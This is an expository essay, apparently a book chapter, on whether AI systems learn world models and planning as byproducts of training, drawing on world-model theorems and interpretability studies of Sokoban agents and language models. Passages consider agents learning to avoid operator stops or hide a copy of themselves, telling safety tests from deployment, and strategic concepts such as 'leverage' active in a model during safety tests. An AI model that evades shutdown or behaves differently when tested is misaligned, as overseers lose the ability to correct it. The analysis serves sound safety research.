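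If each reflex covers only one situation, the number of reflexes would grow like the table of routes, because houses differ and furniture moves. This is less of a problem for rules that cover many situations, and skilled people seem to rely heavily on such rules. In an established field, an expert often sees what to do without deliberating, while a novice tries to reason from consequences and gets it wrong. In recent online debates, some sceptics have argued that training could likewise shape a system to respond well without making it care about any wider result. Others reply that the unreflective way most people get through life is weak evidence of how the most capable minds work.

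Much of this disagreement seems to be about how new the situation is. Experts develop intuition from years of feedback in a field that stays roughly the same. That intuition is less help to someone starting an unusual company or designing the first spacecraft of its kind, and Carlsmith thinks planning is most useful for tasks like these. So we have more reason to expect planners from training on varied, unfamiliar tasks than from training on routine ones.

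Claims that machines need human abilities have a poor record, and Carlsmith's warning about them applies here too. The argument from optimization can still hold, because it depends only on planning improving results, not on tasks requiring it. But if there are other ways to do a task, training may find one of those instead. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed sharply about his premise on incentives, which also covers planners that people build on purpose. David Thorstad gave it a probability of 20 per cent, while the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo each gave it 90 per cent.

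Grace also objects that any pressure towards goal-directed systems has a finite strength. Whether it causes trouble depends on how strong it is and how goal-directed a system has to be before it is dangerous. She describes a possible future in which companies easily build systems without agency, and training never produces an agent unexpectedly. All three premises of the argument could be true in that future. Planning might help with many tasks, and training might be able to find it, but it might always find something simpler first.

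Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already addresses Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the case for AI x-risk avoids them. One could, for example, claim only that some highly optimized systems will become planners by accident. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it gives a developer much less reason to expect any particular training run to produce a planner.

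### Predicting a planner and being one

Language models learn from text written by and about people who had plans. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this could make learned optimizers more likely, because a system that can reason about how people optimize can probably use the same machinery to do its own optimizing. They also suggest that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgment, including internal motives for making one decision over another.

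Suppose a model is predicting the next paragraph of a story in which a burglar has to get past a guard. It may predict better if it works out what the burglar could try and what would happen in each case. That would be planning inside the network, but the goal would be the burglar's, and the model would use the result to estimate how the story continues. Nothing in the network needs to keep planning toward that goal when the next document is unrelated.

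The difference is clearer if the burglar is a fool. A good predictor will produce a foolish plan, because the story is likely to continue that way. A system that chose its output to get burglars past guards would produce a better one. We could also change the character's goal and see whether the model's output changes to match, or whether some preference persists across stories. A persistent preference would be better evidence that the model has a goal of its own, though it might also be a habit of style.

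Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give a reason for caution about such tests in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They find problems with inferring goals from behaviour and with looking for them in a model's internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Hubinger and colleagues instead treat being an optimizer as a fact about a system's internal structure, though they admit that "optimizer" has no general, precise definition. Even if Rajcic and Søgaard are right, the story of the foolish burglar is still useful because the two hypotheses predict different text.

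A model that only predicts what a planner would do may become a planner through further training. Reinforcement learning that rewards the model for completing tasks could strengthen its ability to predict competent, determined people and make it usually behave like them. A model with access to tools can also do real damage by predicting what a burglar would type and then typing it.

### Planning without lasting goals

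A network could plan without having a goal that outlasts its current task. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching the door in a maze. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that searches for doors and an agent that searches for red things score equally well. If the doors in a later maze are blue and other objects are red, the second agent will skilfully navigate to the wrong object. Nobody gave it the goal of finding red things, but nothing in the example suggests that its goal extends beyond the maze.

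In pretraining, the network predicts text that someone has already written, so it can't reduce its loss by steering a document towards an ending that is easier to predict. Looking ahead may still help it predict an author who was looking ahead, but it can start afresh with each document. In reinforcement learning on a long task, however, a score at the end can strengthen the early actions that led to it, so training can favour plans that span the whole task.

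A system trained for results won't necessarily have goals that extend beyond the task. Grace says it isn't clear that training for relatively short-term goals would produce a system with very long-term ones, though it might. She points out that someone whose main concern is to win the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend that time building up resources to invest in better chess.

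## Whether general competence requires a model of the world

A network can plan only if it can predict what its actions will do. The case that planning could arise unintended is therefore stronger if capable systems must learn to make such predictions. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), however, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that a system can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. If this is also true of very capable systems, training might produce them without giving them the model of the world they would need to plan.

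Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with several steps must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. People apply the term "world model" to everything from video generators to learned simulators, as Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. In the theorem, it means specifically a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, with a known limit on their error.

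### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with some probability *P*, which doesn't change over time. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a chain of simple goals in a fixed order, and its depth *n* is the number of simple goals in the chain. A composite goal offers a choice of chains, and completing any one of them is enough. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a composite goal is the length of its longest chain.

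The agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. If its failure rate is δ, its chance of success on every goal of depth *n* or less must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. For example, if the best possible robot would repair the machine or find the engineer 80 per cent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72 per cent of the time. This definition assumes only that the agent is competent, not that it is rational in any wider sense or has a model of the world.

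### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often a stiff door opens when a robot pushes it. We ask the robot to press either a red or a blue button and then push the door 25 times. It achieves its goal if it pressed red and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than *k* times. The robot has unlimited time and can always return to the closed door, so its success depends only on the door and on which button it pressed.

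We raise *k* one step at a time. If the door really opens 30 per cent of the time, the chance of at most 6 openings is about 34 per cent, and the chance of at most 7 is about 51 per cent. So a perfect agent presses blue up to *k* = 6 and red from *k* = 7. Dividing the switching point by the number of attempts gives an estimate of 7/25 = 0.28. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 could press either button at *k* = 7, where the chances are nearly equal, but it has to press red at *k* = 8, so its choices give an estimate of 0.28 or 0.32.

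Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces a complete model. The procedure needs only the agent's choices, so it would work on a system whose weights are secret. Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the button adds one, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. In general, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate satisfies:

|estimate − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

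With δ = 0.1 and *P* = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one has the same bound of 0.105 at depth 451, so longer goals can also make up for frequent failure.

The error bound can exceed the probability of a rare outcome. If *P* = 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.021, roughly twice the probability, so an agent could treat the outcome as impossible and still meet the conditions. Guaranteeing an error of no more than half the probability would require goals of depth 881.

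The proof relies on goals that few people would give a robot, such as betting on how often a door will open. Unsurprisingly, an agent needs to know the odds to do well at every such bet. The theorem doesn't directly cover an agent that is excellent at useful work but bad at estimating frequencies. Richens and colleagues reply in part that their proof uses only a small subset of the possible goals, and that other sets of simple tasks would probably also work.

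*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) showed that simpler choices are enough. The agent chooses between only two chains of events, such as the door opening on the next push or staying shut for the next four. If each push has probability *P* = 0.3 of opening the door, a perfect agent bets on the opening, because 0.3 is more than 0.7⁴ = 0.24. If we shorten the run of failures to three, it bets on the failures, because 0.7³ is 0.343. These two choices put *P* between about 0.276 and 0.318. They are still bets, but they are closer to the judgements ordinary tasks require, such as whether to keep trying a door or look for another way in.

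### Testing the procedure

To test the extraction, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. They then used a simplified version of the procedure to recover the probabilities.

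With goals up to depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Extending the goals to depth 600 reduced these errors only slightly, to 0.155 and 0.031. The average error stayed low even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about the failure rate. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) has since proved a version of the theorem that needs only a low average failure rate, so the low error was probably not due to chance.

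However, the researchers built each agent in this experiment to learn a model from its experience and to plan its actions with that model. The extraction procedure had no access to the model, so the experiment does show that an agent's choices can reveal its model. But only the proof supports the claim that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

### Agents that optimize only the next step

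The bound becomes useless at depth 1. The second theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that this is a fact about short-sighted agents, not a weakness of the proof. If an agent is optimal for every goal it has to achieve immediately after its first action, but need not be any good at longer goals, its choices put no limit on any single transition probability.

This is because the agent only has to know which action is best. Suppose a robot wants to be on the second floor after one move and can take either the lift or the stairs. If both work equally often, either choice is optimal, whether they work 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent, so we can't infer from its choice how likely it is to arrive. We can infer that likelihood from its choices on the longer goals, because there it has to compare different numbers of successes.

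The theorem concerns agents that choose actions, so it does not show that myopic training, which rewards only immediate results and has been proposed as a safeguard, would keep a system from learning how the world works. A network scored on the probabilities it assigns to the next state after each action has to get those probabilities right, and that is a world model by definition. Pretraining also scores a language model on probabilities, but for the next token of a text rather than the next state of an environment. Zhu points out that the text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences, so learning to predict it may also teach a model about the effects of actions, though neither theorem proves this.

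### The good regulator theorem

The idea that control requires a model is much older. In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper called *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Its title became a slogan, and people still cite it as proof that anything able to control its surroundings must contain a model of them.

According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem proves much less. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby counted this deterministic rule as a model of the system, but the rule could be to do the same thing in every state. For example, a valve welded half open would count as a model of the weather if that position kept the water in a tank steadiest in all weather.

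Nayebi connects this weakness with the result about short-sighted agents. A constant response can be good enough for immediate control and fails only when a task requires coordination over several steps. He therefore adds a condition to his theorems that rules out tests an agent could pass by always giving the same answer. The newer theorems are better evidence than the old slogan because they recover probabilities that can be compared with the true ones.

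### A model that nothing uses

Richens and colleagues say they prove that an agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. For example, anyone could reconstruct most of the road map from the table of 999,000 driving routes by noting which places follow each other, so the table contains a model of the roads in the theorem's sense. But the table does no planning, because it only returns a stored answer.

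Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (the exponent itself grows exponentially), so a real network can't store a separate answer for each. But the theorem doesn't show that the network must plan instead. A compact set of rules could capture the same information in a form nobody would recognise as a model. We have to look inside a network to find out whether it uses a model.

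The extraction can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent might know its environment well but plan badly, in which case its choices would be a poor guide to what it knows.

### Hidden states and random choices

The original theorem assumes a deterministic agent that sees everything in its environment. Neither assumption fits a typical language-model agent, which picks its tokens partly at random and can't see what is happening on other people's computers. Cifuentes removed both assumptions.

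The bound is looser for a randomized agent, because random choices can hide what the agent knows. With δ = 0.1, *P* = 0.5 and 25 attempts, the error can be as large as 0.19, compared with 0.105 for a deterministic agent. With 250 attempts it is at most 0.046. The proof also requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that chose at random between every pair of options would succeed at least half as often as the best agent without its choices revealing anything about what it knows.

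The same bound holds when the agent sees only partial or unreliable observations. It holds even if every state looks the same, which is odd because such an agent never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the attempts. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, when it chooses which way to bet. He suspects that the result could fail if slow agents were penalized.

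The definition of success also matters. In this extension, goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can succeed without knowing that it has. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities. Developers can create either situation. An agent has a reason to learn about the parts of a server it can't see if a verifier checks whether the server really works, but not if the verifier checks only the message on the agent's screen.

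Nayebi approaches hidden states differently, by having the agent bet on what it will observe after a given series of actions. To keep its average failure rate low, the agent must usually bet correctly when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If an event is 80 per cent likely, an agent with a failure rate of 5 per cent on that bet can choose the wrong side only about 7 per cent of the time. If the event is 51 per cent likely, the agent could choose the wrong side every time and still have a failure rate of only about 4 per cent. It follows that if two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite confident bets, an agent that does well on both must keep them apart in memory.

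In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for agents that face several environments without being told which one they are in. For example, two buildings might have identical corridors, but the left lever opens the exit in one and the right lever opens it in the other. An agent that nearly always gets out of both must have some information in its memory about which building it is in when it reaches the levers. That information isn't a full model of either building. To recover one, Yamin and colleagues need the agent's memory to hold enough information to answer additional questions about what each action would do next.

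### From a task environment to strategic awareness

An agent that met every condition of the original theorem in the game of Go could still, like AlphaGo, have no strategic awareness. This is because the "world" in these theorems is whatever set of states and actions the mathematician chooses.

Nayebi points out that a competent agent only has to draw the distinctions that its tasks test. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) has a related result: if an agent is competent with a limited set of actions, its choices encode an accurate model of what those actions do, but the model may not cover anything else. General competence in this sense can be quite narrow by ordinary standards.

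The theorems imply something like strategic awareness only if the environment includes the conditions under which the agent itself operates, the agent can change those conditions, and its success depends on them several steps later. For example, an agent might have a week to finish a large calculation on rented computers. If it can request more machines, and the calculation often fails without them, then doing well requires some idea of what more computing power would achieve. If the operator stops any job that exceeds its budget, the agent has to learn what triggers a stop and what it loses when stopped. By learning to do such tasks well, an agent would learn much of what it needs to answer Carlsmith's question about having more computing power, even though none of the tasks mentions power.

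This argument is harder to apply to his other question, about resisting being switched off. The agent might learn that it can save its work before a scheduled restart, or ask someone to postpone it. But it need not learn what would happen if it hid a copy of itself from the operator, unless success at some task depends on knowing that. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which permanent shutdown makes impossible. And because an agent can't go through permanent shutdown 25 times, no one could have it bet on the results. The theorem can cover a loss of access that someone later reverses, but not the irreversible loss that would matter most to a system trying to preserve itself.

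The theorem's weakness for rare outcomes may matter less here, because *P* is the probability of an outcome given the current state and the agent's action. If cutting the power always stops the computer, that transition has a probability of 1 however seldom anyone does it. The original theorem would therefore require an agent to know that cutting the power stops the computer, provided the power supply was part of the environment and someone could turn it back on. A limit on the average failure rate is a weaker requirement, because an agent can meet it while being wrong about a situation that hardly ever comes up.

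The result about hidden environments bears more directly on AI safety. We can think of a safety test and ordinary use as two environments that look alike. The theorem of Yamin and colleagues implies that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must tell them apart if they reward different behaviour. It does not imply this if the same behaviour scores best in both. A developer could unintentionally create pressure to tell them apart, for example by penalising a shortcut in tests when it still earns a reward elsewhere.

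All these theorems set a minimum on what an agent must know to do its tasks, and it may know far more. A language model already has much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the mathematical limits on what tasks can teach it may make little practical difference. Tasks can still affect whether it uses this knowledge in choosing what to do. For example, it would often have reason to use it during a week of work on rented computers, but not in a game of Go.

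## Planning found inside networks that were not built to plan

The theorems about world models do not settle whether a capable network uses its world model to plan. To find out, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from the activations. Even if a probe can use the activations at a sentence's first word to predict how the sentence will end, the network may not have planned the ending.

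But a probe can succeed when there is no plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, even though counting in twos takes no planning. A flexible enough probe can also memorise the answers or solve the task itself, and then its success is weak evidence about the network. A probe may also find information that the network contains but never uses.

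Researchers can control for what a probe computes itself by keeping it small and comparing it with a probe given only the network's input. To learn whether the network uses the information, they need a causal intervention, in which they change an activation and check whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted.

### Two standards for planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for saying that a game-playing agent plans:

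1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

This is close to Carlsmith's combination of a model and a way of choosing, but in a form that researchers can test.

Hanna and Ameisen propose a different standard for language models, whose actions are words. They look for latent planning, which happens in the model's activations rather than in its text. Their forward condition is that an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to write it later, not just as the next token. Their backward condition is that the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

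Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Texas" and already represents Austin at the word "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from later writing "Austin", the representation meets the forward condition. But it fails the backward condition, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

Neither condition requires the model to compare options. A model that settled on the first word that came up and then prepared for it would meet both, but fail Bush and colleagues' second condition. So researchers who report planning in a language model may mean something weaker than planning in a game.

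### A network that plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The risk of such mistakes makes Sokoban a popular test of planning.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network that plays games such as Sokoban. A "model-free" agent has no built-in model of the game or routine for searching through moves, and learns from rewards which action to take. The network is unusual in that it repeats its internal computation several times before each move. These repetitions, called ticks, improved its play, and it rivalled networks designed for planning. According to Bush and colleagues, later work found that agents of this type outperform MuZero at Sokoban. But good play could have come from a complicated set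 of heuristics rather than planning.

Bush and colleagues trained a network of this type on 250 million moves. It had three layers, ran three ticks per move, and played on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes and four targets. They then trained probes on the network's internal activity to predict, for every square, whether the player would step onto it again and from which direction, and whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. The possible answers to each question were up, down, left, right and never.

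The simplest probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square in question. With only 160 adjustable weights, they could do little to work out a solution themselves. They still did far better than probes given the raw board, so the network must have done most of the computation.

When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly joined into routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps. They could also watch the routes grow, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. This resembles bidirectional search, an efficient method that programmers sometimes write by hand. In one puzzle, the network first formed an impossible direct route, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target it would push a box to.

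Bush and colleagues take these revisions as signs that the network evaluates its plans. This part of their case relies on examples, so the second condition has less support than the other two. They have more systematic evidence that the plans improve with time. In 1,000 games, they made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The board stayed the same, but the probes' predictions of what the player would do later became more accurate as the ticks passed. We would expect this if the network was still working on its plan.

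They also examined the network after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The versions whose plans were easier to read also solved more additional puzzles when given extra thinking time.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues made 200 puzzles in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short one. To change its plan, they added to its activations the patterns that their probes had learned to recognise. They marked squares on the short route "never" and added a direction that would start the player or the box on the long one. The network had to work out the rest of the route itself. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

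For comparison, they repeated the interventions with patterns of similar strength taken from untrained probes.

| Intervention | Layer | Success with trained probes | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Player's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Player's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
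| Box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between patterns, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the player's path. The 56.2 per cent success rate is therefore only modest evidence. The contrast in the third layer is much clearer, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the internal plan changed to match the intervention.

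This is good evidence that training for results can produce a planner without anyone writing a search routine. It also suggests that the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues raised isn't always serious, because gradient descent did find a working search. The network resembles their learned optimizers, although the probes revealed routes but no explicit objective for scoring them.

But planning is hardly surprising here. Sokoban players who don't look ahead tend to fail, so training on the game rewards foresight about as directly as training on any task could. The network's design also helps, since its activations have the same layout as the board and the ticks give it time to search. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a version without extra ticks, in a different kind of network, and in a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still an open question whether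 a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Erik Jenner and colleagues as evidence of learned look-ahead inside a chess-playing network. Bush and colleagues point out that the study didn't investigate whether the network could plan more generally. And chess, like Sokoban, is a game that people win by thinking ahead.

### A rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

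Language models are a better test of whether planning can be a byproduct, because pretraining scores them only on the next token. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word with little forethought, perhaps looking for a rhyme only at the end.

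To check, they used a second network that breaks the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line changed along with the ending, since "like a" suits "rabbit" but not "habit". When they inserted a word that didn't fit, such as "green", the model would write a line that led up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, it ended the line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time.

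These results meet both the forward and backward conditions. The model also has two candidate rhymes active at once, which is a small step towards comparing options, though we can't tell from these results whether it considers what kind of line each would produce.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, object that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one closed model. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments without access to the model's weights. Several groups have therefore looked for the same behaviour in models that anyone can download.

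### One word ahead in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen studied five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. They began with unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the noun that will follow.

The largest of the five models wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In a similar task with numbers, models below 14 billion weights could do the arithmetic but got the verb wrong, writing for example that there "are 1 dog". So they could work out the number that was coming without using it to choose the verb before it.

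Features for the coming noun were active before a model wrote the article before it. When Hanna and Ameisen switched these features off in sentences the model had got right, the probability of the correct article fell. In sentences it had got wrong, they raised the features to five times their normal strength, and the probability rose sharply. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

Both effects appeared almost entirely in sentences that needed "an". English uses "a" more often, so a model can usually write "a" by default and needs to anticipate the noun only when that default is wrong. This fits the view that training produces planning when simpler methods stop working.

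Hanna and Ameisen tested the less interesting explanation that the "accountant" feature pushes the model towards "an" directly. When they boosted the noun features while holding all the others fixed, the effect became much weaker, so the noun features must work partly through others that control the choice of article. This is still planning only one word ahead, however, and few people would worry about a system because it can do this.

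Planning a rhyming couplet requires looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines, and the model with 14 billion weights produced a strict rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, generally without planning the line. The rhyme had little influence on how the second line began. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending became active, and the model then used the first line to find the sound it had to match.

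The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases, which meets the forward condition. To test the backward condition, the researchers removed the last word of each new line and asked the model to complete it with the new rhyme. The model did no better than when it started from the original line, so the changes to the earlier words had not made the new rhyme easier to reach.

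They found some smaller-scale exceptions. For example, a feature for "night" was sometimes active before the phrase "in the night". When they strengthened features like this in the middle of children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase leading up to the word. But such features appeared in only a small minority of the couplets.

Hanna and Ameisen suspect that planning is hard to learn, so models learn it piecemeal, after making easier improvements, and start with the cases that reduce their loss most. Pretraining may also reduce the need for planning. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", the next prediction still starts from the correct "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model usually continues from what it has written itself, which could put more pressure on it to plan. They did not test this, but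 if it is right, studies of text prediction will underestimate how much today's agents plan.

### Information that only one model used

Ma and Rui compared probes with interventions in Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3, at sizes up to 70 billion weights. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word at the end of the second line, about eight tokens after the line break. In the largest models, probes at the line break predicted this word much better than probes at the words that followed, and the advantage grew with model size in all three families. In ordinary text, probes trained to predict the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

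Judging by the probes alone, the largest models in all three families seemed to have settled on a rhyme by the line break. Ma and Rui then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, they might run the model on a line that ends in "fright" and on a copy that ends in "fear", replace the first run's activation at the line break with the second's, and check whether the model now rhymes with "fear".

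Only Gemma-3-27B, with 27 billion weights, clearly used the information at the line break. Patching its most responsive layer there produced the other rhyme in 63 per cent of completions (95 per cent confidence interval, 48 to 78 per cent). In every other model, patching the line break had little or no effect, so those models were not relying on the information the probes had detected there. Patching the last word of the first line usually worked, however. Those models seem to use that word directly when they generate the rhyme, as Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3.

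Most of the effect in Gemma passed through five attention heads, the parts of a network that copy information from one position in the text to another. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each, so the interval is wide. Their test covers only the final rhyme, so it addresses the forward condition but not the backward one. They say further experiments would help show whether Gemma normally uses the representation at the line break or responds to it only when someone puts it there.

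Maar and colleagues ran similar experiments on 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, but drew a stronger conclusion, describing implicit planning as universal. They used steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations. For example, they subtracted the average activation for lines ending in one rhyme from the average for another, then added the difference at the end of a couplet's first line. In one case, this changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

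The two groups disagree more about what counts as planning than about the results. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma-3-27B and the older Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In the other models, steering worked best at the last word of the first line. If a model goes back to that word whenever it needs the rhyme, changing the model's representation at that word will change the rhyme even if the model never planned it.

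Maar and colleagues do have better evidence for the backward condition. They removed the last word from each second line and had the model complete that line alone, with nothing to show that it came from a poem. In all 23 models, the new ending had the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must already have favoured that rhyme. A model could still pass this test without planning the whole line, by preparing only the last few words, such as "in the night". Preparing a few words ahead therefore seems common, but there is good evidence in only a few models that the rhyme is fixed at the line break.

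They also tested simple questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". In all 23 models, steering the model towards the other noun at the question mark also changed the article. Some of the models had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. These planned less well than the finished versions, but they still planned, which suggests that predicting text can be enough to produce planning on this small scale.

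### Larger models and longer stretches of text

The downloadable models in these experiments have at most 70 billion weights, less than a fifth as many as the K2 Team's largest model, and they had to plan no more than a line of verse. Work from 2026 has started to test larger models and longer plans, with less clear results.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, looked for planning across whole stories. Four models with between 24 billion and 32 billion weights wrote 500 stories each. Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each event by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. Probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than predictions based only on how often each type occurred overall. Four events is roughly a third of the average story, which had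 about 12.

However, predicting later events in a story doesn't necessarily show that the writer planned them, since a careful reader can often guess where a story is going. Jung and colleagues therefore trained other predictors on the text of the story so far, without the writer's activations. The probes beat both of the main text-based predictors only for the next event. For later events, the probes may have picked up what the story had already made likely, such as that a quarrel will have consequences.

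The researchers also steered one model, OLMo-3.1-32B, towards or away from events that change relationships. At the second-highest of six strengths, steering towards such events raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24. The same method failed in Gemma-4-31B and ruined many of its stories, even though the probes had worked about as well in that model. The OLMo result doesn't show that the model had chosen any event in advance, because the researchers steered it at every token.

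*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, 2026) found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. Models also kept information about correct continuations that they did not end up using. A system would need such information to evaluate plans, a condition the rhyme experiments do not address. But keeping this information does not show that the models compared the alternatives.

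Planning also involves more than one skill, and a model may have some but not others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) notes that language models remain brittle on planning benchmarks even as they improve, and presents evidence for two distinct planning abilities. This is consistent with the piecemeal planning seen in Qwen-3. A model that prepares well for a rhyme may be bad at scheduling deliveries, and vice versa.

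*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) examines Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most capable model in this group of studies. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which internal direction makes the model, on average, more likely to say that word now or later. They checked which of these directions were active as the model worked. When they asked it to count to five while introspecting, the directions for "halfway" and "done" were active, although the model wrote neither word. When they suppressed this whole set of representations, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex internal reasoning.

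A large commercial model can reason in several steps without writing them down, and any elaborate latent planning would need this ability. In safety tests, the researchers found strategic concepts such as "leverage" and "manipulation" active even when the model's output didn't mention them. This is more troubling than a planned rhyme, but the limits of probes apply here too. An active concept of leverage is evidence that the model is representing the idea. To establish that the model is planning to use leverage, researchers would have to show that the concept leads to a particular later action and shapes the steps before it.

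## How models come to understand their own situation

To choose a rhyme before writing a line, a language model needs to know about words. To plan around a safety test or a shutdown, it would also have to understand its own situation. Developers have little reason to teach a model to recognise their tests. If models learn to anyway, that supports the idea that strategically useful knowledge can arise as a byproduct.

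In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) give a demanding, three-part definition of situational awareness. A situationally aware model knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it. It can recognise which of these stages it is in, provided the stages differ. And its knowledge is self-locating, meaning that it applies what it knows to itself. To illustrate this last part, they imagine the actor Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, but he won't look for any until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could know everything engineers have published about safety tests and make no use of it because it hasn't realised that it is a model being tested.

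### What a model reads about models

Pretraining can supply most of the facts a model needs to understand its own situation. Papers, code and social media posts describe how companies train and test language models and where the tests have flaws. A model that learns to predict this text learns much of its content, as it does with text about chemistry or football.

It is less clear why pretraining would teach a network that it is itself a language model. Knowing this doesn't help it predict the text of a recipe from 1990. Berglund and colleagues thought that models at the level of GPT-3 had weak situational awareness at best after pretraining alone. They expected larger models to represent the world in more detail, including earlier language models, the companies that made them and the hardware they ran on. They found it plausible that this representation would eventually include the model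 itself, even if that didn't improve its predictions.

Gradient descent directly favours only knowledge that lowers the loss, so this last step needs more support. The synthetic text in newer pretraining data, such as the K2 Team's, provides some. A network should predict text by an AI assistant better if it recognises the author as an assistant and knows how assistants write, though it could do both without knowing that it will become an assistant itself.

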